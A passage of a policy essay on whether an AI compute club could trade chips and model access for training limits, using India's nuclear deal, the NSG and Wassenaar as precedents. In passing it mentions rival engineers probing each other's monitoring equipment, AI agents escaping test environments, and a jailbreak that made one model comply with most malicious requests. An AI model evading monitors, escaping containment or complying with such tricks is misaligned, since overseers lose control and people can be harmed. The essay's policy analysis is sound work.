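|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,750,000 | 1.7 days | 8.3 days | 16.5 days |
| 90% | 500,000 | 5.8 days | 29 days | 58 days |
| 99% | 50,000 | 58 days | 289 days | 579 days |

These times assume that the closed chips have fast connections and are used for nothing else. The armed forces would want most of them for other work, and training spread over several distant sites would be slower. Even if only a tenth of the 1.75 million chips were free, though, they could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in less than six months. Training with less precise numbers, as many developers now do, can roughly double the speed of an H100 and so halve every figure in the table.

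The percentage that a state declares is therefore a poor guide to what it could do in secret, and the number of closed chips matters more. To prevent a run of 10²⁶ operations within 90 days, the club could leave only about 32,000 chips closed, or less than 1% of this state's total. The percentage was also a poor guide in India, where the plutonium for weapons came from two research reactors that contributed nothing to the 65%.

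Finding the closed sites would also not be enough. Even if everyone knew where a military data centre was and how much electricity it used, they might not know whether it was training a new model or running an old one. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on particular facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency then began to consider everything it knew about a state instead of looking at sites one by one.

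Checks on civilian sites are still worth having if the club is clear about what it wants from them. They can show that the chips the club sold are where the buyer promised to put them, and that commercial laboratories on the state's territory are following the safety rules, though they can't show that the state has stopped training frontier models. The second benefit could be large because companies do much of the riskiest work. Aarne and Petrie similarly point out that secret stockpiles of chips threaten worldwide rules but may not matter to an agreement about particular actors and computers.

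Inspectors at civilian sites might also find evidence of secret training. A government that trained a model in a military compound would probably want its companies to use it eventually. If every model in a declared facility had to have a training record, a model without one would have to be explained. The government could avoid this by restricting the model to military use, but would then give up most of its economic value.

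The records at declared sites would have to be nearly complete. If inspectors could not account for 5% of the computing time on this state's 3.25 million declared chips, the missing time would be enough to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 89 days.

An AI club could also ask for a limit on what the closed sites can do, which India never offered. Before the armed forces moved in, inspectors could count the chips and install the slow links that Scher and Thiergart describe. The armed forces could then run their models in private but would struggle to train a large one. Inspectors would have to return periodically to check the cables, and a government's refusal to allow even that would give the club some evidence about its plans.

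### Why uranium is easier to track

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock, but they may never find out that someone has copied a model onto a portable drive. An operator can also switch chips to different work between visits. The 3.25 million declared chips in the example could together finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 21 hours, so inspectors who came once a month would see nothing unusual. They would need continuous monitoring or records that the operator could not alter.

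A limit on the number of operations used to train a model becomes outdated as training methods improve, whereas uranium enriched to 20% is no more dangerous today than it was in 1970. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed set of computer code before the later stages of training. The models' prediction error, or loss, has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If better methods explain much of the faster fall, the club would soon have to lower its limit, and verification would have to cover smaller data centres, which are harder to find.

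OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt limits based partly on loss. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. It would also be harder for a rival to check than the number of chips, because someone would have to run the model on an agreed text.

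Verifying these commitments could expose secrets. A nuclear inspector can measure the fuel in a power station without learning how to build a bomb, but an AI inspector who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, and a few lines of code may reveal a method that took a laboratory years to develop. Amodo proposes that the two sides agree on a few narrow claims to verify, for example that certain chips are only running models and not training them, and keep everything else private. The pilots are trying to build the equipment for proving such claims.

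Few factories make advanced chips, which in one respect makes commitments on AI easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories could not make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years.

### Would the founders open their own laboratories?

The NPT requires only non-nuclear states to accept safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers have volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection but keep their weapons sites closed to the IAEA. India's plan also opened some civilian plants and kept weapons sites closed, which was part of its appeal in New Delhi. If an AI club inspected newcomers but not founders, it would repeat the arrangement that India had resented for decades, and a state as strong as China would have little reason to accept it.

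The United States and the Soviet Union set a more encouraging precedent. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. They checked what left the factories without needing to see the production lines. Recording the traffic at a data centre's main connection follows the same logic. In 1988 the two countries also measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo offers as a model.

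An AI version could begin with two old clusters, one in each country, that hold no secrets. Chinese engineers would try to cheat American monitoring equipment on one, and American engineers would try to cheat Chinese equipment on the other. This would fit the IFP proposal to use the official AI dialogue to prepare for verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that such cooperation has risks. Engineers who learn how a monitor works may also learn how to defeat it.

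American companies would have more to lose from full inspections, since they lead in many areas and already accuse Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities from their models. They could more easily tolerate foreign inspectors counting chips and checking cables than reading code. A sensible exchange would therefore start with the methods that reveal least. Embedded evaluators could stay under national control at first and publish their findings in a shared format, though neither government would trust the other's evaluators much without some visits of its own.

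The two sides would also have to decide what equal treatment means. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the world has about 20 million advanced chips, the American share is roughly 14.5 million. If the United States opened 65% of its capacity, like the state in the example, it would keep about 5 million chips closed, as many as that state owns in total. A common ceiling of 1.75 million closed chips would be more equal, but the United States would have to open 88% of its capacity to inspectors from a rival.

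## Whether access to chips and models would keep an outside power to its word

Inspectors can report that an outside power has broken its promises, but a report alone does it little harm. The club's main penalty would be to stop supplying whatever it had offered in return for the promises. That would hurt the outside power only if it couldn't keep the benefit or replace it.

### What the club could take back

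Cloud computing is the easiest benefit to withdraw. The customer rents chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, so the owner can end access by closing the account. A delivered chip keeps working for years without its supplier's help, unless it contains the kind of licence check Aarne and Petrie propose.

| Benefit | What the club can stop | What the outside power keeps |
|---|---|---|
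| Cloud computing | All further use | Models it has trained there and copied out |
| Models used over the internet | All further use | Whatever its developers have learned from the answers |
| Chips | New deliveries | Every chip already delivered |
| Chipmaking equipment | New machines, spare parts and servicing | Working machines, until they need parts |
| Published model weights | Nothing | The whole model |
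| Safety research and test results | New findings | Everything it has read |
| Incident warnings | Future warnings | Little of lasting use |

The club should be most reluctant to supply chipmaking equipment. It could withhold servicing if a state broke its word, but a state with enough machines could eventually make its own advanced chips and no longer need the club.

The club cannot use published weights as leverage, because it cannot withdraw them. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, points to Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights spread online in 2023 and which nobody could recall. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Access to the club's private models is therefore worth only as much as their advantage over the best free ones, and the club has less to offer when a member's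 companies publish strong models.

Safety research and incident warnings are easy to withhold, but the club should share them whether or not the outside power keeps its word. If a laboratory there didn't hear how a rival's agents had escaped their test environment, it might repeat the accident, which would harm the members too. The club therefore can't use this information as a reward.

The United States has just shown how a government can restrict access to cloud computing, even in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than a set threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already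 exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat to future shipments gives Washington leverage over data centres it can't switch off, such as those in Malaysia.

This affected Chinese developers immediately. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing from data centres outside China and relied on it to train Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. But the rule covers Chinese companies whatever their safety record, so it doesn't punish breaches or reward good conduct, and a government thinking of joining a club would notice that.

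### When joining pays

The simplest version of the bargain compares computing capacity. Let *A* be the outside power's capacity with access, *D* its capacity without access, and *L* what the club's limits cost it, all in the same units. Joining pays if

*A* − *D* > *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state would have a capacity of 100 with access and 40 without, and that the limits cost it 30. Access adds 60, so the state comes out 30 ahead. If its own factories then raise 40 to 80, access adds only 20 and joining leaves it worse off. The bargain stops paying once home-made chips bring it to 70. (This leaves out the safety gain from joining, which would make the state more willing.)

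The example assumes that total capacity stays at 100 however many chips the state makes. That is reasonable if electricity or a cap set by the club limits the total. If the state could add imports to its own production, its capacity with access would rise to 140, and it would gain as much from joining as before. The club could therefore keep its offer attractive by selling more, but this would make the state a much stronger rival.

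A state that has joined must also find it worthwhile to stay, and that depends heavily on the form of access. Suppose the state breaks the rules at the start of year 1 and the club cuts it off at once. Chips already delivered still work, but assume their value relative to the newest ones halves each year.

| Year | Keeps the rules | Breaks them, access was all cloud computing | Breaks them, access was all delivered chips |
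|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 47.5 |

A state that rented its capacity loses from the first day if it breaks the agreement, but one that owns the chips is ahead for three years, with a total of 225 against 210, and falls behind only in the fourth. If its leaders thought that the next three years would decide who led in AI, the threat of a cut-off would not stop them. The club could reduce this problem by delivering chips in small instalments, or by renting out most of the capacity instead of selling it.

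The state also has to trust the club to maintain access. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the state will lose access for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, while the limits stay in force. It then expects to gain 60 × (1 − *q*) and give up 30, so joining leaves it worse off if *q* is above one half. If the limits lapse whenever the club withdraws access without a breach, the state no longer risks being bound by them for nothing in return, but it still risks having neglected its own chip industry in the meantime.

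### Four years of American controls

China has good reason to think *q* is high. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* traces the reversals in US policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips such as Nvidia's A100, and a year later it widened the restrictions. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 Washington banned the H20 as well, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in unsold stock, and in July it allowed sales again.

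By then China had become reluctant to buy. Its government told companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying the H20, citing possible backdoors, and in August Nvidia asked its suppliers to suspend production. In January 2026 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, with a 25% surcharge going to the American government. The licences banned military use, limited volume and required third-party testing, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

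Few chips reached China. An American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China began approving imports case by case in August, but ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the third quarter, perhaps 80,000 chips at about $30,000 each. It stopped shipping them in November (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

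Beijing took little of the H200 offer, even though it required no limits on training and no inspections of Chinese laboratories. That looks bad for a club that hopes to trade chips for promises. But Chinese companies plainly wanted American hardware, since they rented it abroad and bought it from smugglers. Their government was reluctant, and it would have to sign any agreement with a club. The H200 was also an older design, and nobody has offered China a dependable supply of the newest chips.

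A state without a chip industry behaves differently. The United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025 the United States approved chip exports to two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. The licences are usually read as allowing each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *D* was close to zero for both countries, so almost any access was worth having. But these conditions served American security and business, so they are weak evidence of whether a state would accept burdensome limits on its own AI.

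### How soon China could do without imports

Huawei is China's main hope of replacing Nvidia, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power. The first constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese factories should make much more of it by 2028, but by then the weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

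Its data centres show the same gap. The Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Electricity is not the constraint, because the site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

These comparisons use Nvidia's worldwide sales and the world's largest site, but a government deciding whether to join would compare its own production with what the club would sell it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* comes closer to that comparison, calculating that three million H200s, delivered in 2026, would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. On capacity alone, a large offer would still be valuable to China, and would probably remain so for two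 or three years.

Beijing may nevertheless accept a shortage now to build up *D* for later, since each order for Nvidia chips could be one fewer for Huawei. That argument is weak at the moment, because Huawei can't fill the orders it has. In September it put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The shortage also means China can't yet supply many chips to third countries that a club has turned away.

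More domestic chips would help China only if its developers could use them well. SemiAnalysis' earlier *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that DeepSeek still ran its models for users mostly on Western hardware, and that Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If Chinese laboratories can regularly train strong models this way, *D* will rise faster than the number of chips suggests.

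### Learning from a rival's models

Chinese laboratories have also narrowed the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distill theirs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this complaint about Chinese laboratories.

Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers told The Information that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. According to Parekh, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the best American models were three to six months ahead, and that the lead could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. By that estimate, distillation shortens the American lead by three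 to six months.

A club that offered its models to an outside power would therefore be giving away part of what went into them. It could close the accounts after a breach, but the outside power's own models would keep what they had learned from the club's. If the members wanted model access to work as a reward, they would have to decide in advance how much distillation to allow. They might permit it for small specialised models and forbid it for general ones, though they would have trouble telling from the questions alone which kind the outside power was training.

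The Takshashila Institution cites the success of DeepSeek and Moonshot as evidence that withholding chips no longer stops a country from developing AI. It argues that the controls kept China's leading chipmaker at an older generation of manufacturing, but that developers made up for this with better algorithms, plentiful electricity and a large engineering workforce. Some of that is surely right, but Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on rented Nvidia chips, so its success can't show what Chinese laboratories would achieve with no access. The next year will be a better test because of the cloud rule and the action against distillation.

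### When denying technology works

Goswami's study, also from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, compares attempts to deny technology since the 1970s. He concludes that denial works only if several countries together control the supply, the target can't easily develop the technology itself, and nobody else will help it. Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s met these conditions, though the suppliers also needed intelligence operations and eventually military force. American limits on encryption in the 1990s met none of them, because any competent programmer could write the software.

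China is a difficult target by this standard because it has strong laboratories, a huge home market and other partners. Goswami expects the chip controls to hold it back for three to five years but leave it with an independent, competitive industry within about a decade. He thinks controls on AI models will be less effective because software is easier to reproduce. He recommends denying such targets only the most important technologies, for five to seven years, and offering access in return for cooperation.

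His categories are judgements, and his numbers are mainly illustrations. India's history supports his argument less well than he suggests. After the United States restricted supercomputer sales, India eventually built its own, but only about half of their content is Indian, and he admits that the country still has a long way to go. Epoch AI's production estimates are a firmer basis for judging China's chip supply, and they suggest a slower recovery. Both kinds of evidence still indicate that access is worth most to China now, and that a club that waits will probably have less to bargain with.

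Goswami also describes the 2008 nuclear agreement as an admission that denial had failed against India. Denial had not stopped India from building weapons, but it was still keeping power stations short of fuel, so the suppliers had something to offer India.

### India's fuel and an AI reserve

The decision to join was easy for India. It gained uranium it badly needed and gave up little by accepting the limits, because its weapons programme stayed outside them. An AI club that wanted to restrict training would be asking for much more than India had to give up.

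Uranium also gave the suppliers a different kind of leverage, because a reactor needs new fuel for decades and each one India imported made it more dependent on future deliveries. Chips keep working without further supplies from their maker, so the club's leverage comes from the next generation of chips, which the outside power may want badly but can manage without for a while.

Because of this dependence, India bargained hard for the assurances in its separation plan: the fuel reserve, the help in finding other suppliers and the undefined "corrective measures". The State Department read them as covering only interruptions that were not India's fault, which ruled out a cut-off after a nuclear test.

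An AI club could put the same distinction in writing. It could promise that other members would replace the lost capacity if one member stopped supplying computing for its own political reasons. This would require spare data centres in at least two countries, and the promise would be worthless if one government could forbid all of them to provide the replacement capacity, as the US government can through its control of American chips. The club could also define the corrective measures that India and the IAEA left vague, by agreeing that the limits on the outside power would lapse if nobody restored supplies within a set time.

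A uranium reserve is harder to replicate with chips, because uranium keeps for decades while a warehouse of chips loses much of its value in a few years. A large reserve would also let the outside power break the rules and still have the chips it needs. The club might instead let it keep enough chips to run hospitals, banks and other existing services for a year. The chips would be in small groups joined only by the slow links that Scher and Thiergart describe, so they would be of little use for training. The outside power would also want a copy of the models, because chips can't run a service if the model sits on a foreign company's servers. The club couldn't take that copy back, so it should supply an older model.

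### Suspension and exit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how an agreement to cap the computing power used in training should end. None of the treaties it surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is fulfilled. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year term for the agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely go further, covering loss of human control over AI systems, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member could respond if a state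 outside the agreement began to catch up.

Access to chips complicates both the first term and the notice period. In the invented example, if home-made chips added ten units a year, the outside power would stop benefiting from membership after three years, well before the first term ended. The club would have to improve its offer before then or accept that the outside power might leave. Four months' notice is also too short for a state that has just received a large delivery, because the chips would stay useful for years afterwards. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large clusters. India's 2008 agreement with the United States let either side leave on a year's notice and ask for its exports back, with compensation. Chips would be more practical to return than a used reactor, but only if the departing government agreed to hand them over.

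Finke's proposal does not cover the suspension of benefits after a breach, and it assumes that members can't switch off one another's AI development. A club that supplies computing could partly do so. Its terms might be:

- After a confirmed breach, new chip deliveries and rented computing for training stop at once.
- Rented computing for existing civilian services continues for 90 days, so that the outside power can move them.
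- The outside power's limits stay in force during a suspension for a breach, but lapse on a fixed schedule if the club stops supplying for any other reason.
- Safety research and incident warnings continue throughout.
- Access returns in stages as inspectors confirm that the breach has ended.

Someone has to decide which kind of cut-off has occurred. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, and accused the United States of breaking it. An AI club and an outside power could easily end up in a similar dispute, each claiming that the other broke the bargain first. A panel with members from both sides and a neutral chair could settle some cases, but it would struggle if the evidence came from spies.

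The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is also a discouraging example. Any signatory could give two years' notice, after which the limits on warships ended for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934. An AI agreement could stay in force for the remaining members after one left, but they might not want to continue if that member were China or the United States.

### Selling strength to a rival

The more access adds to an outside power's capacity, the more that power values it, and the more members risk by providing it. In the invented example, joining raises the rival's usable capacity from 40 to 70. Once the rival can reach 80 alone, selling to it does less harm, but members can no longer get promises in return.

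Anthropic argues against selling American chips to China. It says the benefits of computing power compound, because laboratories use it to find better algorithms and, increasingly, to have AI help build its successors. It also notes that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models, and thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict, but it also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, whose interest is the opposite. The executive called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

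Some analysts believe that limited sales would hold China back. Fudan University suggests that a complete ban could speed up the development of substitutes, while limited sales of weaker chips could keep foreign competitors in a "long-term follower position". If Chinese officials see the sales that way, they have another reason to refuse them. The executive's remark and Huawei's unfilled orders suggest that, for now, imports would mostly add to Chinese capacity, so the objection is sound on that point.

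Whether the sale is worthwhile depends on what the limits achieve. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for a larger lead over China. By the same figures, the members might gain a lot if testing and stronger safeguards became a condition of access. That gain would have to outweigh the increase in the outside power's military and surveillance capacity, which inspectors at civilian sites could only partly prevent.

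Renting out computing in members' data centres would be the least risky way to offer access. The members could monitor how much the outside power used and end the contract if it broke its word, and it would be left with no extra chips. China would have to run important work in foreign data centres just after Washington moved to block such rentals, so it would probably ask for the assurances India wanted and more.

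Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. A lead gives Washington more to offer only if it is willing to sell or rent some of the chips that the lead depends on.

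## Whether admitting a rival strengthens a regime or deadlocks it

An outside power can rent a club's chips for years without any say in its rules. India has been in a similar position since 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) opened nuclear trade to it but promised only to consult it about changes to the guidelines. India has also sought a vote since 2016. Giving a state a vote is riskier for members than trading with it, because they can stop selling to a state that breaks its word, but under a consensus rule a state with a vote can block any joint response.

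### India asks for a vote

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. The Obama administration pressed the other members to admit India before it left office. *No decision on India's NSG membership* (World Nuclear News, 2016) reports that the members met in Seoul that June without reaching a decision, and agreed to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT. Jordan and Namibia have since applied. According to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024), the group had made no membership decisions since 2018.

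India doesn't need to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group to buy reactors or fuel, because the group's 2008 exception already allows that. But if India had been a member in 2011, it could have blocked, on its own, the rule that barred exports of enrichment technology to countries outside the NPT. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) reports that India later tried to buy enrichment equipment from France and failed because of this rule. India has told other suppliers that it would try to reverse the rule if it joined, but it would probably fail, since all 48 members would have to agree. Under consensus, then, a new member can block new rules but do little to loosen old ones.

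Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations, objected to India mainly out of loyalty to the NPT. China's reasons changed. By 2015 it was saying that it would not support India while the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Later it insisted that India join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its nuclear weapons. China also called for equal treatment of Pakistan, but Pakistan could not meet that condition either, so many members concluded that China was not serious about admitting Pakistan. Some members and Indian diplomats blamed rivalry, saying China feared that membership would strengthen India's claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

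An AI club could face the kind of demand China made over the missile regime. A state with a veto can insist on a concession in an unrelated negotiation, so China might agree to a new safety test only if Washington relaxed its chip controls.

Members also worried that India, once admitted, would use its veto to keep Pakistan out. Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman who now heads the IAEA, got India to agree in principle not to do so. His plan set criteria that could apply to later candidates, but one government objected to the procedure and others thought the plan favoured India. Hibbs thought that stopping a new member from voting on its rival would also compromise the consensus rule for a very important decision. India still wants the group to judge it on its own record, while Pakistan and China want one set of conditions for every state outside the NPT, a position similar to that of supporters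 of published entry criteria.

In July 2025 the Indian government told parliament that no NSG member "explicitly opposes" its application, though some had raised "procedural objections" (Department of Atomic Energy, *India's Application for Membership to the NSG*, 2025). It added that it had no plans to sign the NPT. But Hibbs found that several important suppliers, including some that officially support India in principle, did not want to admit India or Pakistan yet. They don't have to say so in public as long as China objects.

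India's SHANTI Act of December 2025 sets out more clearly who pays after a nuclear accident. Officials had told Hibbs that India's liability rules were the biggest obstacle to American and French reactor projects, so the law may well bring India more trade. EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* suggested that the law could also help India's membership bid, but that it probably would not overcome China's opposition. The article seems right about China, whose objections concern the NPT and Pakistan.

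India was still seeking support for its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). A month earlier, Tropepi (2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*) spoke on behalf of the NSG's chair at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and said the group's work reinforces the treaty's rule on exports.

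### How powerful members bent the rules

The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the NSG, and their rivalry did the group little harm for almost twenty years. A former American official told Hibbs that the two governments had an understanding to "keep our politics out of the NSG". They shared intelligence to stop South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet government also cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting heavy water in shipments just below 1,000 kilograms, the threshold for controls.

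The Nuclear Suppliers Group is weaker evidence for the consensus rule than it looks. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991. In between, the superpowers were applying rules they had already agreed on, and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. An AI club would have to revise its rules far more often.

After the Cold War the large suppliers began to put their own interests first. Russia justified its reactor sale at Kudankulam by citing its 1988 agreement with India, but did not produce the commercial contract the United States asked to see. In 2001 it supplied fuel for India's Tarapur power station, citing the guidelines' narrow safety exception, but almost all the other members thought this broke the guidelines.

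The United States then asked for much more. According to Hibbs, it at first considered an exception with criteria that India would have to meet. But the United States, France and Russia all hoped to sell India reactors, and they eventually insisted on an exception for India alone, without criteria. Hibbs suggests they may have feared that Israel or Pakistan would meet any published criteria and demand the same treatment.

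China joined the group in 2004, and its later reactor sales to Pakistan followed a pattern that older members had set. Those sales look planned. Hibbs reports that in 2006 Pakistani officials said China intended to export more reactors but would not announce the sales until the American agreement with India had gone through. China could have vetoed the India exception in 2008. Hibbs thinks it may have let the exception pass because the rule would then no longer seem sacrosanct and others would find it harder to object to sales to Pakistan.

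If he is right, China got what it wanted by not using its veto. Majority voting would not have prevented this, since most members accepted the exception. Keeping China out would not have saved the full-scope rule either, because three of the group's oldest members were trying to set it aside.

Hibbs attributes the change to several causes besides rivalry. Governments expected a boom in nuclear power, American influence in the industry was declining, and the group had admitted countries with few nuclear exports, some of whom cared most about the NPT. He relied heavily on conversations with unnamed officials, who may have blamed other countries more readily than their own. But other sources also document the disputes over Tarapur, Kudankulam and Chashma.

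### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports is closer to what supporters of including rivals from the start want. It replaced COCOM, through which Western countries had kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, governments wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology when the Cold War ended. Russia became a founding member in 1996.

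Like the NSG, the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block additions to the control lists. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden responded with national controls on emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These technologies include quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. The national lists differed in wording and coverage, so an exporter might need a licence in one country but not in another.

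In June 2025 the EU's members agreed to adopt the controls together, which took effect across the union in November. Britain introduced similar ones in December, as EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reported. The veto delayed a common European list by about three years but did not prevent it. Wassenaar members that have not adopted the controls can still sell the same goods without breaking its rules.

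Despite Russia's veto, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have still agreed on small changes. In December 2025 all 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine, updated the entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025)). They also dropped controls on some sensors that no longer had military significance. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found similar small updates in the other export control groups, and no serious attempt by any government to dismantle the groups.

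The NSG's technical experts have also kept working. Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) lists a change agreed in 2025 to the temperature range for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand. But the group could not agree on a public statement that year or, for a time, on a chair, according to a report by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary meeting in 2025 because of a dispute over who would chair it.

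Applicants also have trouble getting in. Nine EU countries have waited years to join the missile regime. Montenegro's government says that Russia is obstructing its entry to Wassenaar, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. A member that the European Commission did not name has blocked Albania.

An AI club could face a harder version of this problem over Taiwan, the home of TSMC. If China joined a club that admitted members by consensus, it would almost certainly veto Taiwan's membership. The founders would need to settle Taiwan's status before they gave China a vote, perhaps by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, as the World Trade Organization did.

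### What membership changed

Grossi told EurAsian Times that a state joining the NSG gets timely information, a chance to contribute its own, "confirmed credentials" and a part in coordinating policy. The other members can regularly question its exports. Since 2010 the United States has used the group's meetings to contest China's claim that its sales to Pakistan are exempt. But Grossi stressed that the group has no authority over its members, and its guidelines are not legally binding. India promised in 2008 to follow them anyway, so membership would add little to its formal duties.

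Tarapur is the best evidence that pressure from other members can change a great power's conduct. Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004, after almost every other member objected. It resumed deliveries in 2006 under the same safety clause and met little opposition, because the United States was by then seeking an exception for India. The pressure worked for two years, while the largest members were united behind the rule.

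There is less evidence that membership changed China. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates the country's regulations on nuclear and dual-use exports to the 1990s, well before it joined. China may have adopted them partly to gain acceptance, but in that case the prospect of membership influenced it more than membership itself did. As a member, China has at least justified its sales by the group's own rules, and officials from other member governments told Hibbs they were broadly confident that no supplier would knowingly approve exports to a country seeking the bomb. But China might have avoided such exports even if it had not joined.

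Turkey's entry also suggests that a club has the most influence over a state before admitting it. The group admitted Turkey at the same time as Turkey settled a dispute with the United States over Turkish companies that had worked for Pakistan's black-market nuclear network. In the missile regime, by contrast, members let Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea keep their offensive missiles when they joined, and soon after Russia joined in 1995, it was accused of breaking the guidelines.

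India's behaviour in the three regimes that admitted it between 2016 and 2018 has not won over the doubters in the NSG. One official from an NSG government told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" in those regimes. The official couldn't give details because of confidentiality rules, so outsiders can't judge whether India obstructed useful work or just disagreed with Western governments.

Sharing information with a rival also carries risks. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, warned that a larger Nuclear Suppliers Group would give Moscow direct access to Western suppliers' dealings with their customers. An AI club would handle reports on how models escaped their test environments or helped someone design a pathogen. Members might withhold the most useful details if China joined, or if the United States joined a club that China had founded.

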